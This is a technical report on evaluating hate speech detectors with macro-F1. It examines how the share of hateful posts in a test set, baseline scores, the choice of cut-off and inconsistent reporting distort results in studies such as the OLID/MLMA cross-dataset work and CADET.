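Macro-F1 falls by 31 points when prevalence goes from 50% to 1%, because precision on hateful texts drops sharply. If half of 10,000 texts are hateful, the detector flags 4,000 texts correctly and 500 wrongly. If only 100 are hateful, it flags 80 correctly and 990 wrongly. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) use the same two recalls in *Performance metrics in machine learning* and take prevalence down to 0.1%, where precision is 0.008 and F1 on the rare class is 0.016.

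F1 on the non-hateful class hardly changes as the share of hateful examples falls below 20%, so on a dataset with little hate, nearly all the movement in macro-F1 comes from the hateful class. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) make a similar point about tasks with many labels in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, arguing that macro-F1 gives more weight to rare labels than to common ones.

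The last two columns of the table are the constant baselines. A program that calls everything hateful has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, p, so its F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p) on the hateful class and zero on the other. Its macro-F1 is therefore p ÷ (1 + p). A program that flags nothing has a macro-F1 of (1 − p) ÷ (2 − p). These formulas match the baselines in *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019), the report on a competition that used OLID. Of the 860 test tweets, 240 are offensive, and the reported baselines are 0.22 for always answering "offensive" and 0.42 for never doing so. One of the 104 teams scored 0.171, lower than either baseline.

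A classifier that gives every text the same label has a macro-F1 of 0.33 when the two classes are equal in size. If it always predicts the majority class, its score approaches 0.50 as the other class becomes rarer. A macro-F1 of 0.45 is therefore 12 points above this baseline on a balanced test set, but 2 points below it when 10% of the texts are hateful.

Random guessing can do slightly better than a constant answer. If the prevalence of hateful texts is p, a program that flags a share q of all texts at random has an F1 of 2pq ÷ (p + q) on the hateful class. When q equals p, this F1 is p, the F1 on the other class is 1 − p, and macro-F1 is 0.50 whatever the prevalence. Any other rate of random flagging scores lower. A detector can therefore raise its macro-F1 by flagging about the right number of texts, even if it picks the wrong ones.

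### Why averaging over classes doesn't remove the class mix

Researchers usually choose macro-F1 because their classes are unequal in size, and Zampieri and colleagues give this reason. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) lists their sentence among typical justifications and asks how macro-F1 is supposed to solve the problem.

Opitz calls a metric prevalence-invariant if its value stays the same when a class grows or shrinks while the detector's error rates within each class stay fixed. Balanced accuracy is prevalence-invariant because it averages the recalls of the classes, and each recall uses texts from only one class. Macro-F1 is not, because the F1 of the hateful class depends on how many texts the detector flags, including harmless ones. Doubling the harmless texts doubles the false alarms and lowers the hateful F1. Macro-F1 gives the two F1 scores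 equal weight, but the class mix still affects both scores.

Opitz describes a remedy, which is to rescale the table of right and wrong answers as if both classes were the same size and then calculate the metric. The detector above would then score 0.85 on any test set. Anyone who knows the two recalls can do this, but macro-F1 alone isn't enough, because many pairs of recalls give the same score.

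Few papers define their metric or justify choosing it. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from recent SemEval competitions, where macro-F1 was the most common metric. Only 24% gave a formula, about 11% gave a sensible argument for their metric, and 74% gave no argument or just called it standard.

### Two formulas with the same name

Opitz and Burst (2019) point out in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that two formulas share the name "macro-F1". The usual one, used throughout this report, calculates F1 for each class and averages the results. The other averages precision across the classes, averages recall across the classes, and calculates a single F1 from the two averages.

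Opitz and Burst prove that the second version is never lower than the first, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. With two classes, the gap can come arbitrarily close to 0.5. In one of their examples, adapted here to hate speech detection, a test set has 100 hateful posts and 10,100 harmless ones. The detector flags every post except 100 harmless ones, so it is wrong about 98% of the posts. F1 is 0.02 on both classes, so the usual macro-F1 is also 0.02. Precision is 0.01 on the hateful class and 1 on the harmless class, while recall is 1 and 0.01. Both average 0.505, so the second version, which is computed from these averages, is 0.505.

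Such extreme cases are rare, but the two versions can easily differ by several points when hate is scarce. The detector in the first table would score 0.85 on either version at 50% prevalence. At 10% it would score 0.76 on the usual version and 0.78 on the second, and at 1% it would score 0.54 and 0.66. Opitz and Burst also generated 1,000 random datasets with a 95-to-5 class split and guessed every label by coin toss. The highest score was about 0.41 on the usual version and 0.56 on the second.

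The two versions can rank detectors differently too. Opitz and Burst recommend the usual version because the other rewards detectors that lean heavily towards one class. Opitz quotes a team that tuned its program for one version in a 2023 competition before learning that the organisers were using the other.

### Moving the cut-off

On a fixed test set the prevalence can't change, but the cut-off can. Lowering it raises recall on hateful texts and lowers recall on harmless ones. An example from Baygin and colleagues shows how much this matters. They generated artificial scores for 2,000 test cases, 10% of them positive, and chose five cut-offs by different rules on a separate validation set. The last two columns follow from the recalls they report.

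| Rule for choosing the cut-off | Cut-off | Recall, positive | Recall, negative | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 on the positive class | 0.568 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Default | 0.500 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 0.415 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Lowest cost, if a miss costs as much as 20 false alarms | 0.353 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
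| Recall of at least 0.95 on the positive class | 0.280 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Every row uses the same scores and therefore ranks the cases in the same order, but macro-F1 varies by 15 points, while balanced accuracy varies by less than 3. The rule with the best macro-F1 is also the worst choice for someone who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

Lipton and colleagues showed that the cut-off that gives the highest F1 on the positive class is half that F1. Flagging one more text adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, if the text is hateful with probability s, adds 2s to the numerator on average. Flagging it therefore raises F1 only if s is more than half the current F1. The rule assumes that the scores are true probabilities, in which case the best cut-off can never exceed 0.5. Baygin and colleagues' best cut-off was 0.568, so their artificial scores must overstate the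 chance of a positive. Detectors' scores are often unreliable in this way, so it is safer to choose the cut-off on validation data.

Cross-dataset tests make the problem worse because a detector learns from its training dataset how common hate is, as well as what it looks like. A detector trained on a dataset where 5% of posts are hateful will tend to give low scores and will flag too few posts on a dataset where half are hateful. The usual cut-off of 0.5 can therefore be far too strict or too lenient on another dataset, even if the detector ranks the posts well.

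### Two detectors retrained on a rebalanced dataset

Arango and colleagues' attempt to repair Waseem and Hovy's dataset shows how hard it can be to interpret a rise in macro-F1. They trained two detectors, one by Badjatiya and colleagues and one by Agrawal and Awekar, first on the original tweets and then on their own rebalanced version. Each time they tested on 9,000 HatEval tweets, 3,783 of them hateful. Macro-F1 was higher for both detectors after training on the rebalanced version, and Arango and colleagues took this as further evidence that the concentration of tweets among a few authors had hurt the detectors' performance.

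The counts below are calculated from the reported recalls, so they may be off by a few tweets. The last row shows the score for flagging the same number of tweets at random.

| | Badjatiya, original data | Badjatiya, rebalanced | Agrawal, original data | Agrawal, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets flagged, of 3,783 | 473 | 2,436 | 499 | 3,303 |
| Harmless tweets flagged, of 5,217 | 214 | 3,005 | 339 | 3,521 |
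| Share of all tweets flagged | 8% | 60% | 9% | 76% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.472 | 0.541 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.542 | 0.534 | 0.533 | 0.599 |
| Macro-F1 of random flagging | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Both detectors flagged far more tweets after retraining. For Badjatiya and colleagues' detector, the extra flags explain the whole improvement. It flagged about 4,750 more tweets, and 41% of them were hateful, which is about what random selection would give, since 42% of the whole dataset was hateful. Recall on hateful tweets rose by 52 points, recall on harmless ones fell by 54, and balanced accuracy fell slightly.

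Macro-F1 can also be raised without retraining, by randomly flagging 30% of the tweets that the detector trained on the original data lets pass. The expected macro-F1 is then 0.528, higher than the retrained detector's 0.516. Balanced accuracy would fall to 0.529, since random flags contain no information about hate. Under the version of macro-F1 that averages precision and recall over the classes first, retraining would have lowered the score from 0.589 to 0.534 instead of raising it.

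Agrawal and Awekar's detector did improve. It flagged roughly 6,000 more tweets, 47% of which were hateful. Its recall rose 74 points on hateful tweets and fell 61 points on harmless ones. Its macro-F1 rose 7 points, whereas flagging tweets at random at its new rate would have added only 1.

But even this doesn't prove that the detector learned to recognise hate better from the rebalanced data. Balanced accuracy also depends on the cut-off, although less than macro-F1 does in Baygin and colleagues' example. The original detector flagged only 9% of the tweets, so it missed much of the large hateful class and its balanced accuracy couldn't be far above 0.5. With a lower cut-off, it might have done as well as the retrained one. Comparing the two on a ranking measure that doesn't use a cut-off, such as average precision, could settle the question.

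The rebalancing also raised the hateful share of the training data from 32% to 42%, which by itself tends to make a detector flag more text as hateful. Capping the amount of text from prolific authors may well have helped too, but this experiment can't separate the two effects.

Arango and colleagues emphasize F1 on the hateful class, which rose from about 0.21 for both detectors to 0.53 and 0.62. A detector that flagged all 9,000 tweets as hateful would score 0.59.

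### Test sets that are mostly offensive

The class mix has an even larger effect in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, the 2026 study that tests a detector across English, French and Arabic. The detector is a multilingual version of BERT trained on OLID's English tweets. Its macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID's own test set and much lower on MLMA, the three-language dataset. On the English part of MLMA, it fell by 36 points, which the study calls the "dataset effect" because the language is the same. The study calls any further fall in French or Arabic the "language effect" and concludes that the dataset effect dominates.

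| | OLID | MLMA English | MLMA French | MLMA Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test tweets that are offensive | 28% | 88% | 80% | 73% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.795 | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.254 |
| Always "offensive" | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Macro-F1 if recalls had stayed as on OLID | 0.795 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

All three MLMA scores are lower than the score for answering "offensive" every time. The study gives no constant baseline for MLMA. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and Sun, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, gives one of 0.42 for OLID.

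The last row of the table estimates how much of the fall comes from the class mix alone. On OLID, the detector found 163 of the 240 offensive tweets, a recall of 67.9%. Its macro-F1 of 0.795 implies that it correctly classified about 558 of the 620 other tweets, a recall of 90%. With these two recalls and the class mix of the English MLMA tweets, the formula gives a macro-F1 of 0.61.

About 18 of the 36 points of the "dataset effect" would have appeared even if the detector had worked as well on MLMA as on OLID. The French and Arabic test sets are more balanced, so class mix lowers their scores less. Adjusting for class mix changes the study's main comparison.

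| | Dataset effect | Language effect, French | Language effect, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.364 | 0.065 | 0.177 |
| After allowing for the class mix | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

On this estimate, the change of language lowers macro-F1 more than the change of dataset in Arabic and nearly as much in French. The exact split depends on whether class mix or recall is changed first, because their effects on macro-F1 don't simply add up. Changing recall first would require knowing the recalls for each MLMA test set. But the published comparison clearly mixes the detector's errors with the make-up of the test sets.

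The rest of the drop in macro-F1 is real. If the detector did no worse than guessing, scores this low mean that it found between 39% and 55% of the offensive English tweets, 20% to 28% of the French ones and about 4% of the Arabic ones, where it flagged almost no tweets at all.

The cut-off may again explain part of this failure. When training on OLID, the researchers gave errors on the rarer class more weight, so that both classes counted equally. Ideally, a score of 0.5 from such a detector means that the text gives no evidence either way. In a collection that is 88% offensive, a tweet like that still has an 88% chance of being offensive, but the detector gives it a score of only 0.5.

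The class mix depends on the study's broad label mapping. Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues built the dataset for *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019) by searching for slurs, demeaning phrases and controversial topics. Of their 5,647 English tweets, 1,359 are labelled "normal", but 698 of these also carry a hostile label and so count as offensive under this mapping. Counting them as not offensive would lower the offensive share from 88% to 76%. A detector that kept its recalls from OLID would then have a macro-F1 of about 0.71 instead of 0.61.

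The annotators also agreed very little. Ousidhoum and colleagues report an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 for English, 0.24 for French and 0.20 for Arabic, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the detector's apparent errors are probably on tweets that five other annotators would have labelled differently.

### How much of the later gains is real?

The study next trained the detector on OLID and half of MLMA together, using three methods. Macro-F1 on the other half rose by 8 to 11 points in English, 20 to 27 in French and 40 to 43 in Arabic. Labelling every tweet offensive would have raised it by 4, 8 and 17 points. Randomly flagging the same share of tweets as were actually offensive would have brought all three scores to 0.50, a rise of 7, 13 and 25 points.

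A detector with no ability to recognise offensive tweets could have achieved between about half and 85% of the gain, depending on the language and method. The detectors ended 1 to 4 points above 0.50 in English, 6 to 14 in French and 15 to 18 in Arabic. The French and Arabic results show that the detectors learned something useful from the new data, but the English result gives very little evidence of this.

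The gains are largest in Arabic, where the classes are most even, and smallest in English, where they are least even. The study cites this order as support for its conclusion about class balance, but the macro-F1 formula alone produces the same order of scores. A detector that kept its OLID recalls on all three test sets would score 0.61, 0.68 and 0.72.

The best macro-F1 scores after joint training were 0.54, 0.64 and 0.68. If each of those detectors had equal recall on both classes, their recalls would be about 65%, 70% and 71%. Most of the 14-point gap between English and Arabic would then come from how class mix affects macro-F1.

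The constant baseline also changes how some of the study's smaller experiments look. A fresh model trained on only 50 or 200 English MLMA tweets repeatedly labelled every tweet "offensive". By the formula, such a model scores 0.47, 4 points higher than the detector trained on all of OLID.

The team also continued training the OLID detector on 500 English MLMA tweets, then retested it on OLID. Macro-F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248 in three runs, which the study describes as damage to the original task. The lowest score is close to the 0.22 that comes from labelling every tweet offensive. Unless that run did worse than guessing, it flagged about 97% of the inoffensive tweets, so it had probably learned to label nearly everything offensive. A higher cut-off might have recovered part of the loss, so the scores don't show how much of its ability to tell the two classes apart the detector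 had lost.

### Where macro-F1 is a good choice

A detector that ignores the rare class can have high accuracy but scores poorly on macro-F1. It also scores poorly on balanced accuracy, so this is no reason to prefer macro-F1 to balanced accuracy.

A better argument for macro-F1 is that it reflects precision. The detector in the first table has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 at any prevalence, but at 1% prevalence 93% of the posts it flags are harmless, so moderators would spend nearly all their time dismissing false alarms. Its macro-F1 of 0.54 is some indication of this problem, which balanced accuracy does not show.

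Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for balanced accuracy but acknowledge this weakness. In one of their examples, two programs check 1,000 language-model answers for policy violations, of which there are 83. The first program finds 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and the second finds 47 with 69 false alarms. The first scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), but the second scores higher on macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68). The first program finds 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, and whether that is better depends on what happens to flagged answers.

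Collot and colleagues want to compare how often different models break the rules, and the first program is clearly better for that. A program that flags a share h of violations and passes a share n of acceptable answers will flag a share hx + (1 − n)(1 − x) of a model's answers when a share x of them are violations. When x rises, the flagged share rises h + n − 1 times as much. This factor is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a higher balanced accuracy makes differences between models easier to see. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best of three checking programs 75% of the time, and choosing by macro-F1 found it 71% of the time.

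Precision matters much less to social scientists comparing the amount of hate on two platforms than it does to a moderator. A detector with a recall of 0.8 on hateful posts and 0.9 on other posts would flag 11.4% of posts on a platform where 2% are hateful and 12.8% where 4% are. Both figures are far too high, but the difference between them is 70% of the true difference, a proportion that can be predicted from the two recalls.

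The argument from precision also requires a test set with about as much hate as the platform where the detector will run. Few public datasets have this. The detector from the first table would have a macro-F1 of 0.85 at the 42% prevalence of HatEval's English dataset, but 0.76 at the roughly 10% that its organisers found before they raised the share. When a dataset's share of hate has been raised like this, macro-F1 reflects a higher precision than moderators would get in practice.

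Macro-F1 is more reliable for comparing detectors on one fixed test set, because the class mix is the same for all of them and can't explain a difference between their scores. Opitz suggests that macro-F1 may be popular because it favours classifiers that do well on every class and predict each class about as often as it occurs, which is a reasonable goal on a given dataset.

The comparison also needs each detector's cut-off to be chosen by the same rule, without using the test labels. The OLID competition came close to such a comparison. Most teams trained on the same tweets, a third of which were offensive, and all were tested on a set where 28% were offensive. Class mix is therefore unlikely to explain the winner's macro-F1 lead of 0.829 to 0.815. The lead could still depend on the choice of metric, as close results often do. Opitz re-examined a 2017 competition on the sentiment of tweets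 in which two teams tied for first place on macro recall, but one of them fell behind three other teams on macro-F1.

In a cross-dataset grid, all the detectors in one column are tested on the same dataset, but they were trained on datasets with very different shares of hate. The detector trained on the dataset with the largest share will tend to flag the most and may get the highest macro-F1 for that reason alone. Along a row, one detector is tested on several datasets, so the class mix changes as well. Readers can infer little about the detector from a difference in macro-F1 between two cells of the same row unless they know the prevalence of hate in both test sets and, preferably, the recall for each class on both.

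## Holding out a style of hate

A cross-dataset test changes the platform, topics, annotators and class mix at once, so a low score is hard to explain. In leave-one-style-out testing, researchers train a detector without one style of hate and then test it on that style. This is meant to change only the way people express hate. A detector should keep most of its performance if it recognises hostility to a group, and do badly if it only recognises slurs.

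Explicit and implicit hate allow two such tests. For explicit-to-implicit transfer, researchers train a detector on explicit hate and non-hateful posts, then test it on implicit hate and other non-hateful posts. Implicit-to-explicit transfer swaps the two styles. Readers also need the score of a detector trained on the held-out style and tested on the same posts. Implicit hate is hard to detect even for a detector trained on it, and without this comparison that difficulty looks like a failure to generalise.

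### Where the non-hateful posts go

Only hateful posts can be sorted by style of hate, so researchers have to decide which non-hateful posts go with the explicit hate and which go with the implicit hate. That decision sets the prevalence of hate in each part. The table shows five ways to divide the non-hateful posts in an invented dataset with 2,400 explicitly hateful posts, 600 implicitly hateful ones and 7,000 others. Researchers would then split each part into training and test posts. The last column gives the macro-F1, on the implicit part, of a detector that finds 60% of implicit hate and correctly labels 90% of non-hateful posts.

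| Rule for the non-hateful posts | With explicit hate | With implicit hate | Prevalence, explicit part | Prevalence, implicit part | Macro-F1, implicit part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share them all | 7,000 | The same 7,000 | 26% | 8% | 0.68 |
| Divide at random into halves | 3,500 | 3,500 | 41% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Divide at random, in proportion to the hate | 5,600 | 1,400 | 30% | 30% | 0.76 |
| Match one to each hateful post by topic | 2,400 | 600 | 50% | 50% | 0.74 |
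| Sort by slurs (200 posts contain one) | 200 | 6,800 | 92% | 8% | 0.68 |

If the two tests share the same non-hateful posts, a detector raises the same false alarms in both, so any difference in its errors comes from the hateful posts. But the shared posts must stay out of training, or the detector can memorise them and appear to raise almost no false alarms. The proportion of hateful posts also differs between the tests, so recall on hateful posts is a better comparison than macro-F1.

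Dividing the non-hateful posts randomly between the training and test sets avoids the overlap, and dividing them in proportion to the number of hateful posts in each set also makes the prevalence equal. But a detector may still be able to guess the label from the topic, for example if most of the implicit hate is about immigration and few of the non-hateful posts are.

Matching by topic removes that shortcut, because each hateful post has a non-hateful counterpart about the same group or subject. IsHate, a dataset from *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages* (Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues, 2023), makes matching easier because it records which group a message is about even if the message isn't hateful. Matching leaves 4,000 of the invented posts unused and produces a test set with a far higher share of hateful posts than a platform has. The matched posts are also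 harder to tell apart, so the detector would probably classify fewer than 90% of the non-hateful ones correctly.

Sorting non-hateful posts by slurs or by a toxicity score treats them as if they also had a style of hate. Few non-hateful posts contain slurs, so nearly every post in the explicit part is hateful. Training on that part gives a detector hardly any non-hateful examples, and a detector tested on it can score very well by flagging everything.

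### CADET

The most ambitious recent study of this kind is *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which the Web Conference accepted for 2026. The researchers hypothesise that the setting of a post, such as the platform and its moderation rules, influences the writer's motivation, choice of target and style. In their account, those three shape the text, but only the motivation and the setting determine whether the post is hateful. For example, a strict platform may lead its users to insinuate rather than speak openly, and a detector could then mistake the way people write on that platform for a sign of hate.

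Their detector, CADET, tries to separate these influences. RoBERTa turns a post into a list of numbers, from which small networks derive four shorter representations, one each for motivation, target, style and setting. The classifier that decides whether the post is hateful reads only the motivation representation. Several penalties during training are meant to keep the four apart:

- An auxiliary network tries to recover the setting from each of the other three representations, and CADET learns to make it fail.
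- Another penalty grows when the four representations overlap.
- A decoder has to rebuild the post from all four, so that together they retain its content.
- CADET switches the style from explicit to implicit, or the reverse, and is penalised if its prediction changes.

The central idea is to penalize the classifier when switching a post's style changes its prediction, since hostility to a group should count as hate however politely someone words it. But under the printed formulas, this penalty is always zero. The classifier uses only the motivation numbers, which stay the same when the style is switched, so the two predictions are identical. The program may calculate the penalty differently, for instance by rebuilding the post and encoding it again.

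Zhao and colleagues tested CADET on IsHate, the Implicit Hate Corpus, DynaHate and AbuseEval, which adds explicit and implicit labels to OLID's tweets. In their version of AbuseEval, 32.9% of tweets are labelled hateful. That matches the share of offensive tweets in OLID, so "hateful" very likely means "offensive" in their version.

DynaHate has no labels for style, so an entry counted as explicit if it contained an overt slur or epithet and as implicit if it didn't. Under this rule, a plain threat without a slur counts as implicit. The DynaHate results are therefore about hate with and without slurs, a narrower question than whether a detector can recognize insinuation.

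They compared CADET with ten other detectors, including BERT, RoBERTa and HateWATCH, an earlier method that also tries to separate hateful content from signs of platform and group. For explicit-to-implicit transfer, they report an average macro-F1 of 0.81, a relative gain of 13% over the strongest competitor. The printed scores average 0.815 for CADET and 0.70 for HateWATCH, the next best, a gain of 16%. For implicit-to-explicit transfer, they report an average of 0.885, but that average counts the AbuseEval score as 0.90, while their table gives 0.99.

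### What the printed scores measure

The text describes the F1 column as macro-F1, but for several detectors it seems to contain something else. On IsHate's implicit part, BERT has a precision of 0.69, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.82. If the recall were an average over both classes, 1.00 would mean that BERT made no mistakes, and its precision would also be 1.00. The three figures are consistent with scores for the hateful class alone. BERT flagged nearly everything as hateful, and its true macro-F1 was probably about 0.47.

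Zhao and colleagues released their data as the *Implicit-Explicit Hate Speech Corpus (IE-HSC)* (Zhao, Wan and colleagues, 2026), with a description that gives the size and hateful share of each part. The last column below is calculated from those shares.

| Test part | Posts | Share hateful | BERT | HateWATCH | CADET | F1 on the hateful class of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
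| **Trained on explicit hate** | | | | | | |
| IsHate, implicit | 9,673 | 67% | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, implicit | 4,028 | 36% | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| AbuseEval, implicit | 2,060 | 14% | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| DynaHate, implicit | 6,021 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| **Trained on implicit hate** | | | | | | |
| IsHate, explicit | 2,732 | 86% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
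| Implicit Hate Corpus, explicit | 301 | 71% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| AbuseEval, explicit | 589 | 98% | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DynaHate, explicit | 2,206 | 66% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

When the test posts are explicit, a program that flags every post averages 0.88, higher than any of the ten competitors and slightly below CADET's 0.91. CADET scores higher than this program only on DynaHate, where BERT scores 0.90.

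AbuseEval is the extreme case. Its explicit test part has about 578 hateful tweets and 11 others, so a detector that flags tweets at random will have a precision of about 0.98. CADET has a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 1.00 there, which is what flagging every tweet would give.

Zhao and colleagues removed CADET's training penalties singly and in groups to find out which parts of the detector matter. They seem to have used this same test, since the full detector's scores match those for AbuseEval. Precision stayed at 0.97 or 0.98, while recall ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. Because the test has only 11 non-hateful tweets, the F1 scores reflect little besides how often each version labelled a tweet hateful.

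The scores also form an odd pattern. Removing the penalty for a changed prediction lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.75, the largest effect of any single penalty, even though that penalty is always zero under the printed formula. Removing four other penalties together lowered F1 to 0.70, but removing seven gave 0.89. DynaHate would provide a better test of the penalties because each of its test parts has hundreds of non-hateful entries.

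Some detectors' scores must measure something different from BERT's. HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities, has a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.46 on AbuseEval's explicit part. If these were scores for the hateful class, HateBERT would have correctly flagged about 266 tweets and wrongly flagged about 288, but the test part has only 11 non-hateful tweets.

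HateBERT's scores may be averages over both classes. A detector that flagged 92% of the hateful tweets and all 11 non-hateful ones would have an average precision of 0.49, an average recall of 0.46 and a macro-F1 of 0.47, almost exactly HateBERT's results. Its F1 on the hateful class would be 0.95, far above the 0.61 reported for BERT. HateWATCH's precision and recall on this part also cannot be scores for the hateful class alone. So the table probably mixes two kinds of score, and the reported 13% gain over the strongest competitor may compare one kind with the other.

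CADET's own scores seem to be for the hateful class only. On the explicit part of the Implicit Hate Corpus, its precision is 0.74 and its recall is 0.89. If these were averages over both classes, a recall of 0.89 with this class mix would require a precision of at least about 0.83.

### What CADET may still show

If the scores for BERT and CADET are for the hateful class, each detector's precision and recall, along with the share of posts that are hateful, determine what share of non-hateful posts it correctly left unflagged. The table gives recall on hateful posts, recall on non-hateful posts, and their average, which is balanced accuracy. The figures for non-hateful posts are approximate because they were calculated here from rounded scores, and for the explicit part of AbuseEval they are based on 11 tweets.

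| Test part | BERT: recall on hateful / non-hateful | CADET: recall on hateful / non-hateful | Balanced accuracy, BERT | Balanced accuracy, CADET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate, implicit | 1.00 / 0.07 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, implicit | 0.87 / 0.18 | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| AbuseEval, implicit | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| DynaHate, implicit | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
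| IsHate, explicit | 0.49 / 0.97 | 0.91 / 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, explicit | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.89 / 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| AbuseEval, explicit | 0.44 / about 0.5 | 1.00 / about 0 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| DynaHate, explicit | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

For implicit-to-explicit transfer, CADET seems no better than BERT at telling hateful posts from others. On IsHate, CADET finds 91% of the hateful posts, compared with 49% for BERT, but it also wrongly flags 43% of the other posts, compared with 3% for BERT. BERT might have had similar results with a lower cut-off. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, CADET has the higher printed score, but its true macro-F1 would be about 0.56 and BERT's about 0.65.

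Explicit-to-implicit transfer looks much better. CADET's balanced accuracy is 12 to 40 points higher than BERT's on all four datasets, and a change of cut-off or class mix is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The conclusion also holds if CADET's scores in this direction are averages over both classes, because its balanced accuracy would then be the printed recall, between 0.67 and 0.95.

Still, there are reasons to wait for a replication before crediting the causal design. Zhao and colleagues trained CADET with a sampler that balances the classes and a loss that gives the rarer class more weight. They trained the competing detectors on the same posts with their recommended settings, which may not have included either. This matters a great deal on AbuseEval, where the explicit training part has about 28 non-hateful tweets among 2,353 and BERT learned to flag everything. Training RoBERTa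 with the same balancing as CADET would show how much the rest of the method adds.

By the IsHate paper's figures, the dataset has at most about 3,200 implicitly hateful messages, but the released implicit parts have about 32,500. The dataset has a field that records how a message was artificially varied, so most of the extra messages are probably machine-made variants. The number of non-hateful posts is close to the original. The implicit test may therefore contain many versions of the same few hateful messages, and the variation itself might help a detector recognise them.

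CADET's result on the Implicit Hate Corpus is almost suspiciously high. It was trained on about 1,200 tweets, none of them implicitly hateful, and reached an F1 of 0.79 on implicit hate. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) trained much larger models on thousands of implicitly hateful tweets from the same corpus. Their best F1 on the hateful class was 0.74, or about 0.77 if adjusted to the class mix of CADET's test. The two studies used slightly different selections of tweets, but one would still expect a detector trained on implicit hate to do clearly better.

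The counts are the only evidence of how Zhao and colleagues assigned non-hateful posts to the two styles. The explicit parts contain about 40 of AbuseEval's 8,840 non-hateful tweets and about 415 of the 13,290 non-hateful posts in the Implicit Hate Corpus. Giving both styles the same posts would not produce such numbers, and neither would a proportional random division. A rule based on slurs or a toxicity score would, and DynaHate's entries were divided by slurs.

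### Rewriting the same hate

Zhao and colleagues also tried to change only the style. They had GPT-4 reword 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets as implicit hate, keeping the targeted group and the message. People then checked the results, and only 375 passed. They trained detectors on explicit hate alone and tested them on these rewordings.

This is a good design, because a missed post can't be due to a new topic or a different annotator's idea of hate. But all 375 posts are hateful, so the test measures only recall, and a program that flags everything would find them all. The reported macro-F1 scores are 0.76 for CADET, 0.68 for HateWATCH, 0.63 for *PEACE*'s detector and 0.56 for HateBERT. If these are F1 scores on the hateful class, where precision must be 1.00, the detectors found about 61%, 52%, 46% and 39% of the posts, respectively.

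Zhao and colleagues also had hateful statements reworded into non-hateful ones, to check that detectors weren't flagging any reworded text, but they left these out of the scores. Publishing the share of these that each detector flagged would show whether CADET recognises more hate or just labels more text hateful.

### Holding out a region of a model's internal map

In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) avoided the class-mix problem by requiring the training and test parts to have the same share of each class. They used a model's representation of the posts to decide which kinds to hold out, so nobody had to label the style.

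The researchers first fine-tuned a model on a hate speech dataset and took the list of numbers it uses to represent each post. Posts that the model treats as similar have similar lists, so a clustering algorithm can sort them into groups. The researchers then assigned whole groups to the training or test part until the test part had 10% of the posts and the right class mix. In one version, the test groups could come from anywhere in the space these lists define. In a harder version, called the closest split, the test groups formed one connected region as far as possible from the rest. The researchers then trained a new model on the training part and tested it on the test part.

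They did this with BERT, a smaller BERT, HateBERT and RoBERTa, on HateXplain and a Reddit dataset of 22,317 comments, 23.5% of them hateful. F1 on Reddit's hateful class was about 0.82 with a random split and mostly between 0 and 0.25 with the closest split. On HateXplain's three classes, macro-F1 fell by about 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below.

Züfle and colleagues had set aside another 10% of HateXplain at random, and on those posts the same detectors did about as well as ones trained on a random split, so the problem was not simply poor training data. It also affected all four models, since a split built with one was hard for the other three.

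It is less clear what the held-out posts have in common. On Reddit, detectors' performance dropped more when more categories of hate keywords were under-represented in training, with a correlation of 0.47. On HateXplain, the drop was larger when the training and held-out posts shared fewer words. The number of under-represented targeted groups had no significant correlation with the drop.

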